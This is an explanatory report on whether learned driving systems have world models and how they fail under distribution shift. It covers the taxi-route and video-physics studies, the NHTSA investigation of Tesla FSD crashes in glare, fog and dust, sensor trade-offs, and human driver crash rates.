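The environment is described as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, such as frost causing ice. A local intervention changes one variable from its value v to f(v) without regard to the other variables, for example by forcing the road to be icy. A mixture applies one of several local interventions, chosen with given probabilities. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its average payoff falls below the best achievable average.

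If the regret stays within δ under every mixture of local interventions, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the causal links and their probabilities approximately. For each variable v, the reconstructed probability P′ satisfies

|P′(v | its causes) − P(v | its causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

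A small example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a driver chooses between summer and winter tyres before a trip, and winter tyres are the better choice when the chance of ice is above 50 per cent. An observer wants to find the driver's estimate p of the normal chance of ice. She says that someone will ice the road artificially with probability q and otherwise leave it alone, so the total chance of ice is

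q + (1 − q)p

She raises q from zero, and the driver switches to winter tyres when q passes 0.375. At that point the total is 0.5, which gives p = 0.2. If she repeats this with the temperature held below freezing, she learns how likely ice is when there is frost. With enough questions of this kind, she can work out which variable causes which.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The agent has to do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables, including hidden ones.
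- It is told which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unannounced shift is at least as hard.
- The best decision has to depend on the state of the environment.
- The decision must not change the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Choosing tyres doesn't affect the ice, but braking affects the car behind.

The last assumption puts driving outside the theorem as Richens and Everitt proved it. They expect that the theorem can be extended, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

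Even with that extension, a planner that fails at dusk may still have a world model. Under the theorem, robustness to every shift requires a causal model, but it doesn't follow that an agent that fails under one shift has no such model.

A defender of the argument could cite another result from the same paper, that a complete causal model is enough to work out the best decision under any of these shifts. But this result applies only if the model covers everything relevant, including how a filter changes the pixels, and the agent knows that the filter is there and uses its model to decide. A car that fails behind yellow glass violates at least one of these conditions, which doesn't prove that it has no world model. It may have a great deal of information about pedestrians but none about filters.

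Robustness to a few tints doesn't show that a driving model has a world model either, because the theorem requires robustness to a far larger set of shifts. The theorem shows that an agent's choices across all those shifts contain the same information as a causal model, but not that any part of the network works like a simulator.

### Taxi routes that break under detours

Testing for a world model directly is easier when researchers know exactly what the world looks like. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the street map of Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks through the city. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of turns, and neither network received a map. Both almost always chose a legal next turn, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the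 shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

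The shortest-route training examples averaged about 40 symbols, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one into roughly a third of routes. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. A driver who has only followed the shortest route has never had to recover from a mistake, and a model trained by behaviour cloning without recovery data has the same weakness.

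The random-walk network was much larger and had about 39 times as much training data. Its size doesn't explain its better results, because an equally large network trained on slightly varied shortest routes did as badly as the smaller one, with only 4 per cent of its routes valid when the chance of a detour was 10 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the street map.

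Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal signals of the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. From these signals they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The network also used the signals. When the researchers edited its internal representation of the taxi's position to place the taxi next to its destination, the network's next move usually took the taxi there.

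They traced the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position. Its signals for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current position weakens, the network can mistake that intersection for another and make a turn that is legal only at the other one. The signal became much weaker when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data and 5.4 per cent of one test. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised success on the hardest detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so losing track of position explains some of the failures but leaves many unexplained.

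A person who knows a city well can leave the underground by the wrong exit and walk confidently in the wrong direction. An observer might conclude after a minute that they didn't know the streets. Vafa and colleagues could judge the network only by its outputs, and the same outputs can come from a network with an incorrect map or from one that has lost its position on a correct map.

### Video models outside their training range

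Learned predictors can fail at prediction itself. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell. The generators received three frames and had to produce the rest.

When a rolling ball's size and speed were within the training range, the model's error in the ball's velocity was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that came from the measuring method alone. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce this error. For a medium-sized model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

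With new combinations of familiar objects, however, the generator did better after training on more combinations. Kang and colleagues used scenes with four out of eight types of object, which gives 70 combinations. After training on six of these, the generator produced physically implausible videos for 67 per cent of new combinations. After training on 60, the figure was 10 per cent. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so quantity may have helped as well as variety.

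The errors suggested that the generators were copying the most similar training example. Colour appeared to matter most in determining similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball within a few frames. So a predictor that is nearly perfect on familiar scenes can still make errors when a colour changes. Nobody tested people on these videos, and Kang and colleagues point out that scientists took centuries to formulate Newton's laws.

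Today's large video generators can still produce videos that look good but break physical laws. *Principia* (2026) found that all six models it compared scored around 0.8 for visual quality, but between 0.14 and 0.42 for obeying physical laws consistently. The two scales aren't comparable, but the better-looking models were no more likely to get the physics right. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split among models that generate driving scenes. Those with convincing textures often violated physics, while those with stable geometry produced less realistic behaviour.

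A model can also fail to apply physics that it gets right elsewhere because the scene looks different. In *Apple-π* (2026), video models did worse on real footage than on simulated footage governed by the same laws. The paper attributes most of the drop to trouble identifying and tracking objects in realistic images. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) found that video models had learned physical laws to varying degrees but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained networks they were built on could handle.

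### Planners with a world model in bad weather

Having a world model does not by itself determine how well a planner drives at night or in rain. On nuScenes, *World4Drive* (2025) compared two planners that both have one. The newer planner had 63.7 per cent fewer collisions than the older one, LAW, at night and 68.8 per cent fewer in rain. The paper explains that changing light normally interferes with the training of these world models, which learn by predicting later observations from earlier ones.

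Comparing a world-model planner with another kind of planner is also inconclusive. *GraphWorld* (2026), which plans with a world model, reports average collision rates of 0.17 per cent in simulated snow, 0.16 in rain and 0.17 in fog. *DIVER* (2025), which generates paths by gradually removing noise, reports 0.09 in snow, 0.15 in rain and 0.21 in fog. The world-model planner did better in fog and worse in snow, but the two papers may have used different settings.

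These tests used recordings. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing camera and other sensor input barely changed the standard nuScenes scores.

For unfamiliar situations, closed-loop tests are more informative. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each familiar route in the simulator CARLA with one that has the same location and traffic but a single deliberate change. The seven recent driving models it tested relied on regularities in their datasets and in the simulator. *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) is more hopeful. It reports that a world model trained on a four-lane stretch of road about 150 metres long also worked on a two-lane road and a crossroads. But it gives only a few examples, and the new roads were also simulated.

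### How far the two explanations compete

Beckmann and colleagues varied both the training data and the training task of the taxi networks, which allows a rare direct comparison. In the table, "intersections" is the share of intersections they could reliably identify from the network's internal signals, and "streets" is how often they could read off the correct next intersection for a legal turn. All figures are percentages.

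| Training | Intersections | Streets | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied shortest routes, large network | 17.1 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6 | 89.2 | 63.1 |
| Random walks, smaller network | 99.7 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| The same, also trained to predict its next internal state | 99.9 | 94.8 | 78.5 |

Training a network of the same size on random walks instead of shortest routes produced both the map of the streets and most of the ability to handle detours. The random walks also supplied nearly three times as much data, but that difference seems too small to explain the improvement. Adding an explicit prediction task improved the map by 13 points but success with detours by only one.

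The network trained on shortest routes has no proper world model because its training data were too narrow. Much of the dispute about driving models may likewise be between two explanations that are both true, narrow data and a poor world model. A network learns its world model from data, so narrow data can damage the encoder, the predictor or both.

The explanations imply different remedies. People who blame the data expect broader recordings to be enough, while Byrnes expects that matching people from the same experience will require some new way of learning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether a system can learn a true model of how an environment behaves from watching video alone, or whether it also has to act in that environment. Evidence from turn-by-turn directions through a city, with no images or other traffic, can't settle that question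 for cars.

The published comparisons of driving planners change too many things at once to isolate the effect of prediction. A better test would train two planners with the same encoder on the same footage, one with a prediction task and one without, and then evaluate both in closed-loop driving. A world model should help most when snow hides the lane lines or a van hides a pedestrian, because the planner can use earlier frames to infer what is hidden. Prediction should help much less with a tinted filter, which hides nothing.

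## What has gone wrong on real roads in glare, fog and darkness?

The most detailed public record of a camera-based system failing in poor visibility comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect what is on the road. It steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary.

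NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

That crash happened in November 2023 on Interstate 17 in Arizona, just after five in the afternoon. Johna Story, 71, had got out of her vehicle to direct traffic around cars that had already crashed in blinding sun, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. A Tesla Model Y hit her at high speed. Carscoops reports that the Tesla's video shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead. Arizona police said the sun was in the driver's eyes, according to *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*. The low sun affected the car's cameras and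 the driver meant to back them up at the same moment.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and was reviewing six more incidents (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers all vehicles equipped with FSD, an estimated 3,203,754, whether or not they have shown a fault.

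### A warning that came too late

When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the camera images had become too poor and to warn the driver. NHTSA's main concern is this degradation detection system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

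A late warning is of little use at motorway speed. A car at 110 km/h covers about 31 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels about 112 metres before it stops. With only one second's warning, the driver would crash before touching the brake.

NHTSA has not published a description of how the detector works, but its questions to Tesla suggest a trained classifier that scores each situation and acts when the score passes a threshold. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks about two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it requests the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the threshold that triggers the failsafe. Distribution shift can also affect such a detector, which may fail to recognise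 a dust cloud as a problem if its training data included little airborne dust.

The threshold is a compromise between missed warnings and false ones. In an invented example, the cameras are badly degraded in 10 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches nine of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others would produce about 100 false alarms and nine genuine alerts. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to ten, but the detector might then catch only six of the degraded minutes and miss four instead of one.

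NHTSA is asking what Tesla changed to reduce false detections in poor visibility, which cause needless braking, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. It is also asking why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. A better detector might have warned those drivers earlier or slowed the cars, but NHTSA doesn't say which, or whether the update would have prevented any of the three crashes. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions.

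In April 2025, Tesla said that a capability called direct photon counting eliminates the image degradation that glare causes, according to the NHTSA memo that closed the first phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA has since asked for a technical description and test results. If the name means that the network receives measurements closer to the sensor's raw output, the change could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. A raw image with 12 bits per pixel has 4,096 brightness levels instead of the usual 256. The change couldn't restore detail in pixels that the sun had already saturated on the sensor.

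Tesla has been more confident in public than in its analysis of the nine crashes. NHTSA quotes a company post saying FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions" and one by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, saying it can operate in "all conditions". Musk was replying to a post with a video that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each statement is accurate. Tesla didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the investigation, according to Transport Topics.

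Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for details of the crashes, photon counting and false detections (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in mid-October, lists the investigation without an outcome. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and ends in closure or a push for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one could run until about September 2027.

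Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). The nine crashes all involved earlier versions. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) reports that the company has also started to carry passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. A warning to the driver is no safeguard in the Cybercab, so the car has to slow down or stop by itself when its cameras are degraded.

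### Glare, fog and dust

Each of the nine crashes could involve distribution shift, information loss, or a failure to notice either. The published summaries establish only the last of these with any confidence. A better-trained network might have found the vehicle ahead in the same images, depending on how much information about it they still contained.

In fog, that depends heavily on distance. If an object has contrast C₀ against its background up close, then at distance d its contrast is roughly

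C(d) = C₀ · e^(−3d/V)

where V is the visibility, the distance at which contrast has fallen to about 5 per cent. Take a black car in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, and let the fog behind it have a brightness of 180 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At 50 metres, the car is about 40 levels darker than the fog, which is easy to detect. At 150 metres the difference is two levels, and ordinary image noise can hide it.

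If a model misses the car at 50 metres in this fog, it is brittle, and more foggy training data might help. At 150 metres, the camera has lost the information needed to detect the car, which training can't restore, so the correct response is to drive more slowly. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car that can detect obstacles only within 50 metres has to stay below about 65 km/h to stop in time.

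Digital Trends mentions a driver who said FSD failed to slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. If his account is right, the car was going too fast even if its cameras couldn't see the train, because a driver can tell that fog is limiting the view without knowing what is behind it.

Airborne dust reduces contrast much as fog does, but a dust cloud can appear within seconds, which leaves a detector less time to react. Dust is also probably rarer than fog in training footage, so distribution shift is more likely to contribute to failures.

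Glare is harder to classify because it can cause both information loss and distribution shift. Pixels near the sun in the image saturate and lose their information. Further away, light scattered by the windscreen and lens lowers contrast but may leave cars visible. The scattered light looks different when the glass is dirty or the sun is at another angle, so a network could fail on it through distribution shift alone. In Arizona, the first cars had crashed in the glare before the Tesla arrived, apparently with people driving, which makes some information loss likely.

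NHTSA has asked Tesla for video of each crash, which could help to settle this. If people who watch the footage can point out the car ahead several seconds before the impact, the images contained enough information for the network to detect it. If they can't, that is weaker evidence that the information was missing, because the saved video may contain less detail than the network received.

### Crashes without miles

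Nobody can tell from the nine crashes how much glare or fog raises FSD's crash rate. That requires two rates:

crashes in poor visibility / miles in poor visibility

crashes in good visibility / miles in good visibility

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather or light. If FSD had covered a billion miles (again an invented figure), and 1 per cent of them were in heavy glare, fog or dust, nine crashes would be a rate of 0.9 per million miles. If only 0.1 per cent were, the rate would be 9 per million. Even with the right mileage, the rate would be uncertain because nine crashes is a small number. If crashes happen independently, the 95 per cent range for the expected count runs from about four to 17.

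The count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before it, so some drivers may have taken over before the impact. Other drivers probably took over in time to avoid a crash, so those FSD errors were never counted. Some may switch FSD off whenever they see fog, which would leave FSD driving in milder conditions.

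Tesla could probably estimate the missing mileage. A car's position and the time give the angle of the sun, and weather records would show where fog was likely. Tesla could then compare FSD with manual driving in the same conditions, though drivers choose when to use FSD.

### Pedestrians at night

The Tesla investigation mostly excludes darkness, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear ordinary rain. Controlled night tests are more common for automatic emergency braking, which is meant to stop a car when a collision is about to happen. Its sensors and detection software face the same problem as those of a self-driving car, but it doesn't plan a route, and a person is normally driving.

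In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested pedestrian braking in four saloons on a closed track. In daylight at 20 mph (32 km/h), the cars avoided hitting an adult dummy crossing the road in only 40 per cent of runs. At night, AAA found the systems ineffective.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, found a similar pattern on public roads in 2022. Cars with pedestrian braking had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. The reduction was 32 per cent in daylight and 33 per cent on lit roads at dawn, dusk or night, but there was no measurable difference on unlit roads in the dark. Because the comparison is between drivers with the system and drivers without it, it shows that the system gave drivers no detectable help on unlit roads in the dark. It does not show that the system detected less than the drivers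 did.

The IIHS then added a night test to its ratings, and only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade. Those four showed that some cars on sale could brake for a pedestrian in the dark with ordinary equipment.

A later IIHS experiment, published in January 2025, comes closer to a pure appearance shift. Three cars drove towards a dummy crossing the road at night in different clothing, including a reflective jacket and reflective strips like those road workers wear. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. The IIHS concluded that high-visibility clothing may prevent some systems from recognising a pedestrian.

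Reflective strips make people easier for human drivers to see and remove little information from the image. The Subaru's results show that a car could do the task. So where the strips stopped a car from braking, that car was brittle, perhaps because people in such clothing were rare in its training data. The manufacturer may also have set a high threshold for braking so that the car wouldn't brake hard for a reflective road sign.

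In darkness, cameras also lose information. Musk has said that the main difficulty for Tesla's cars at night is detecting low-contrast animals in weak light, such as small, dark ones on grey asphalt, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. This is hard partly because light arrives in random amounts. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N. By day, a patch of asphalt might send 10,000 photons to a pixel and a dark cat 9,000, a difference ten times as large as the variation of about 100. At night, the same pixel might get 100 photons from the asphalt and 90 from the cat. The difference and the variation are then both about 10, so one pixel isn't enough to distinguish the cat from the asphalt.

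Averaging over 25 pixels reduces the variation from 10 to 2, which makes the cat detectable again. A nearby or large animal covers enough pixels for this, but a small, distant one doesn't. More night footage would help a network learn to combine the pixels well, but it can't make up for too few photons.

### Why lidar and radar change the problem

Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and radar sends out radio waves. Both measure what comes back, so they don't need daylight or headlights.

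| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | needs headlights or street lamps | works | works |
| Low sun | can saturate | mostly works | works |
| Fog and dust | loses distant objects | loses range | mostly works |
| Falling snow | loses contrast, lens may be covered | stray reflections from flakes | mostly works unless snow covers it |

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* claims that the conditions in the Tesla crashes have little effect on radar or lidar. This is reasonable for radar, but it understates fog's effect on lidar. Fog droplets are about 10 micrometres across, larger than the wavelengths of visible light and lidar's infrared, so they scatter both. A car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, so they pass most droplets almost undisturbed.

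Radar's weakness is its coarse angular resolution. The smallest angle it can resolve, in radians, is roughly the signal's wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.039, or about 3.9 metres at a distance of 100 metres, slightly more than the width of a lane. Such a radar may detect a stationary object ahead without showing whether it is in the car's lane or beside the road. High-resolution radar narrows the angle by using a larger effective antenna.

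In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Elon Musk argued that vision had become so good that adding ordinary radar would make the cars less safe. He accepted that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek's editor replied that it did. In a post quoted by Jalopnik, Musk also argued that because people drive with eyes and brains, cameras and neural networks should be the general solution. But people also crash in glare and fog, so cars that copy human senses will have some of the same blind spots.

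A simple calculation illustrates Musk's worry. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10 per cent of obstacles and each give a false alarm in 1 per cent of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 1 per cent of obstacles, but false alarms rise to about 2 per cent. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent, but it misses 19 per cent of obstacles.

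Radar is much more useful in glare. If glare makes the camera miss 80 per cent of obstacles while the radar still misses 10 per cent, a car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses 8 per cent. A good system would rely on the camera on a clear day and on the radar in low sun, but to do that it has to detect that the camera is degraded. A car with radar therefore still needs the kind of detector that failed in the Teslas.

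Having more types of sensor also doesn't guarantee a better result. The Honda and the Mazda in the IIHS clothing test combined a camera with radar, while the Subaru, which did far better, used two cameras and no radar. The Cruise car that hit a bus in 2023 had correct lidar data and rejected it.

Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which remains private. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has asked for the tests and discussions behind it. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar detects things cameras miss, but admits that it doesn't know what the document says.

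Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, uses 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars in its current system, according to Yeniçağ. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that AI can't do much about something it can't see. He said Waymo had found when training its models that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor working together than with one or more removed.

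That is plausible for darkness and glare, but Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so. Axios points out that standards requiring more sensors and testing would favour Waymo over newer rivals, including Tesla. Axios gives no figures for the improvement and no breakdown by weather. Even if robotaxis crash less often than people overall, that wouldn't show how much lidar contributes, because Waymo also uses detailed maps and chooses where its cars drive.

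### When robotaxis stop for the weather

A driverless car has to wait out conditions it can't handle. In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars stopped in dense fog in San Francisco and blocked traffic. Stopping was safer than driving on without being able to see, but other drivers may not see a stopped car in fog until it's too late. A company can avoid that risk by taking its cars off the road before the weather turns. On Christmas Day 2025, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area after a flash-flood warning.

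Flooded roads are difficult for every sensor on the car. Cameras and lidar may detect the surface of the water, but muddy water hides the road underneath, and radar can't measure the depth either. A map shows where the road should be but not whether the flood has washed it away. The car can treat any standing water of unknown depth as impassable, but then it will refuse to drive through many harmless puddles. Alternatively, it can estimate the depth by comparing the water's edge with a stored map of the road's height.

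Waymo has tested its cars in snowy parts of Michigan and New York State. When snow covers the lane markings, a stored map can help a car find its lane. The map doesn't show how slippery the road is, so the car has to set its speed based on the weather, the behaviour of its own wheels and other traffic.

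## How often do human drivers fail, and how much do changed conditions hurt them?

A person driving in snow also has to guess how slippery the road is, and sometimes guesses wrong. How often human drivers fail depends on what counts as a failure. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles in 2024 and that 39,254 people died in traffic crashes, a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles.

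The rate has fallen since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, the second lowest since records began in 1975. The agency estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The 2024 figures are more useful for comparison because they also cover less serious crashes.

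### From deaths to dents

Two other counts include less severe crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) estimates how many police-reported crashes left a car needing a tow or hurt someone outside a vehicle. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates the total number of crashes, including those missing from police records.

| Event in 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Miles per event |
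|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| Person injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 1.4 million |
| Crash with a car towed or a non-motorist hurt | 2.88 million | 87 | 1.1 million |
| Police-reported crash | 6.18 million | 188 | 533,000 |
| Any crash, including unreported ones | about 13.1 million | about 398 | about 251,000 |

The United States has about 241 million licensed drivers, and most crashes involve more than one driver. On average, a driver is in a police-reported crash about once every 22 years and in a crash of any kind about once every 10 years. At the 2024 rate, an average driver would be in a fatal crash about once every 4,300 years.

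The last row of the table is much less certain than the others. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 53 per cent of crashes in 2019 had no police report. Its estimates are 60 per cent for crashes that only damaged property, 32 per cent for those that injured someone, and zero for fatal ones. The 53 per cent figure gives about 13.2 million crashes for 2024, close to the National Safety Council's estimate. But NHTSA's telephone surveys of drivers implied that 47 per cent of crashes went unreported in 1981 and only about 30 per cent in 2010. With 30 per cent, the 2024 total would be 8.8 million.

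The telephone surveys probably missed many small crashes. Blincoe and colleagues based their rates partly on insurance records, which contained far more damaged cars than drivers mentioned in the surveys. Their figure also includes crashes that drivers reported but police didn't file because the damage was too slight. The damage threshold for filing ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, so police may file a crash in one state but not file one with the same damage in another.

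Deaths are the most dependable count because NHTSA records every fatal crash and only samples the rest. But whether a mistake kills someone also depends heavily on other factors, such as seat-belt use, speed, the design of the car and the distance to a hospital. Among car occupants who died in 2024 and whose seat-belt use is known, 48 per cent weren't wearing one, compared with 13 per cent of those who survived the same crashes. Between 2023 and 2024, deaths fell by 4.3 per cent with no clear change in police-reported crashes, which rose by 0.7 per cent, within sampling error.

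Minor crashes are a better guide than serious ones to how often people make mistakes, and they are common enough to give precise rates, but many go unreported. A comparison between two groups of drivers can give different results for deaths, injuries and minor damage, even when all three counts are correct.

### One death in ten billion decisions

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance converts the death rate into a measure of how reliable people are. She assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. With about one death per 100 million miles, that gives

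100 × 100,000,000 = 10,000,000,000 decisions per death

or a success rate of 99.99999999 per cent. (The essay prints one nine too many.) For comparison, she cites text-generating models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which reached about 99.997 per cent. By her reckoning, people are about five orders of magnitude more reliable, which is a factor of 100,000. She thinks this explains why self-driving cars took so long: researchers usually score a model by its average performance, while a car has to match people's worst-case performance.

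Vance calls her numbers rough. She says one could dispute how to count drunk drivers and how often a really bad decision would be fatal, but she is confident that people will come out many orders of magnitude ahead however one calculates it.

Drunk drivers hardly affect the death rate on this scale. In 2024, crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 11,904 people. Excluding all those deaths, but none of the miles, lowers the rate from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles, or from one death per 8.4 billion decisions to one per 12 billion.

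The other caveat matters far more. The chance that a decision leads to a death is a product of three probabilities:

P(death) = P(error) × P(crash, given an error) × P(death, given a crash)

Vance calculates the left-hand side and treats it as P(error). A commenter on the essay objected that drivers make many more than 100 decisions per mile and can correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. If so, P(error) could be far larger than one in ten billion.

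### Errors that end in nothing

Naturalistic driving studies can test this objection because they record ordinary driving, including mistakes that cause no damage and are not reported to the police. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study (2006), the best-known early example, used cameras and motion sensors to record 100 cars around Washington, DC, for about a year. Researchers at Virginia Tech used the sensor data to find moments of hard braking or swerving, then watched the video to see what had happened.

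Researchers identified 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents in roughly two million miles of driving. In a near-crash, someone had to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a collision. For every crash, there were about 11 near-crashes and 120 less serious incidents.

Together, these events happened about once every 220 miles. At Vance's figure of 100 decisions per mile, something went visibly wrong in about one decision in 22,000, a success rate of 99.995 per cent. The text-generating models have almost exactly the same success rate.

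This is only a rough count of driver errors. It includes some events that other road users started, and the sensors miss errors that don't lead to braking or swerving, such as overlooking a stop sign at an empty junction. The volunteers were also younger than average and drove more in heavy traffic. Together, these problems might change the count by a factor of ten, but one event per 220 miles is about 380,000 times as frequent as one death per 84 million miles.

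Most of that factor comes from what happens after the error. The driver may notice the drift and steer back, or the car behind may brake in time. If the cars do collide, it is usually at low speed, and belts and airbags protect the occupants. One of the essay's commenters suggested giving road and vehicle engineers some credit for the nines of reliability, and another pointed out that drivers slow down when they see something ahead that they don't understand.

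Vance's figure fairly describes the whole system of drivers, cars and roads. It doesn't mean that a driving model can make only one wrong decision in ten billion, because an automated car shares the same roads with the same forgiving drivers. But the car must keep its mistakes recoverable. That skill is part of what makes human drivers reliable, and behaviour cloning often fails to teach it.

### What "94 per cent human error" measures

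Advocates of replacing human drivers often cite another figure, that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. It comes from a NHTSA survey in which investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash they recorded a critical reason, often the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the road or weather in another 2 per cent. Santokh Singh, who summarised the results for NHTSA in 2015, warned that the critical reason was not meant as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

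The 94 per cent is a share of crashes, so it doesn't measure how often people make errors or how often an error ends in a crash. If drivers improved enough to halve the crashes attributed to them, and the number of other crashes stayed the same, every 100 original crashes would fall to 53. Human error would still account for 47 of those, or 89 per cent.

Looking for the last failure also tends to hide the effect of conditions. If a driver enters a fog bank at 90 km/h and hits a stopped lorry, an investigator may well record that he was driving too fast for the conditions. That counts as driver error, even though the same speed would have been harmless in clear air. The 2 per cent attributed to the road and weather is therefore not an estimate of how many crashes would be prevented if the weather were always good.

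Automation would not necessarily prevent 94 per cent of crashes either. It would remove drunk and sleepy drivers, but a computer can make some of the same errors as people, such as misjudging what another car will do, and it also makes errors of its own.

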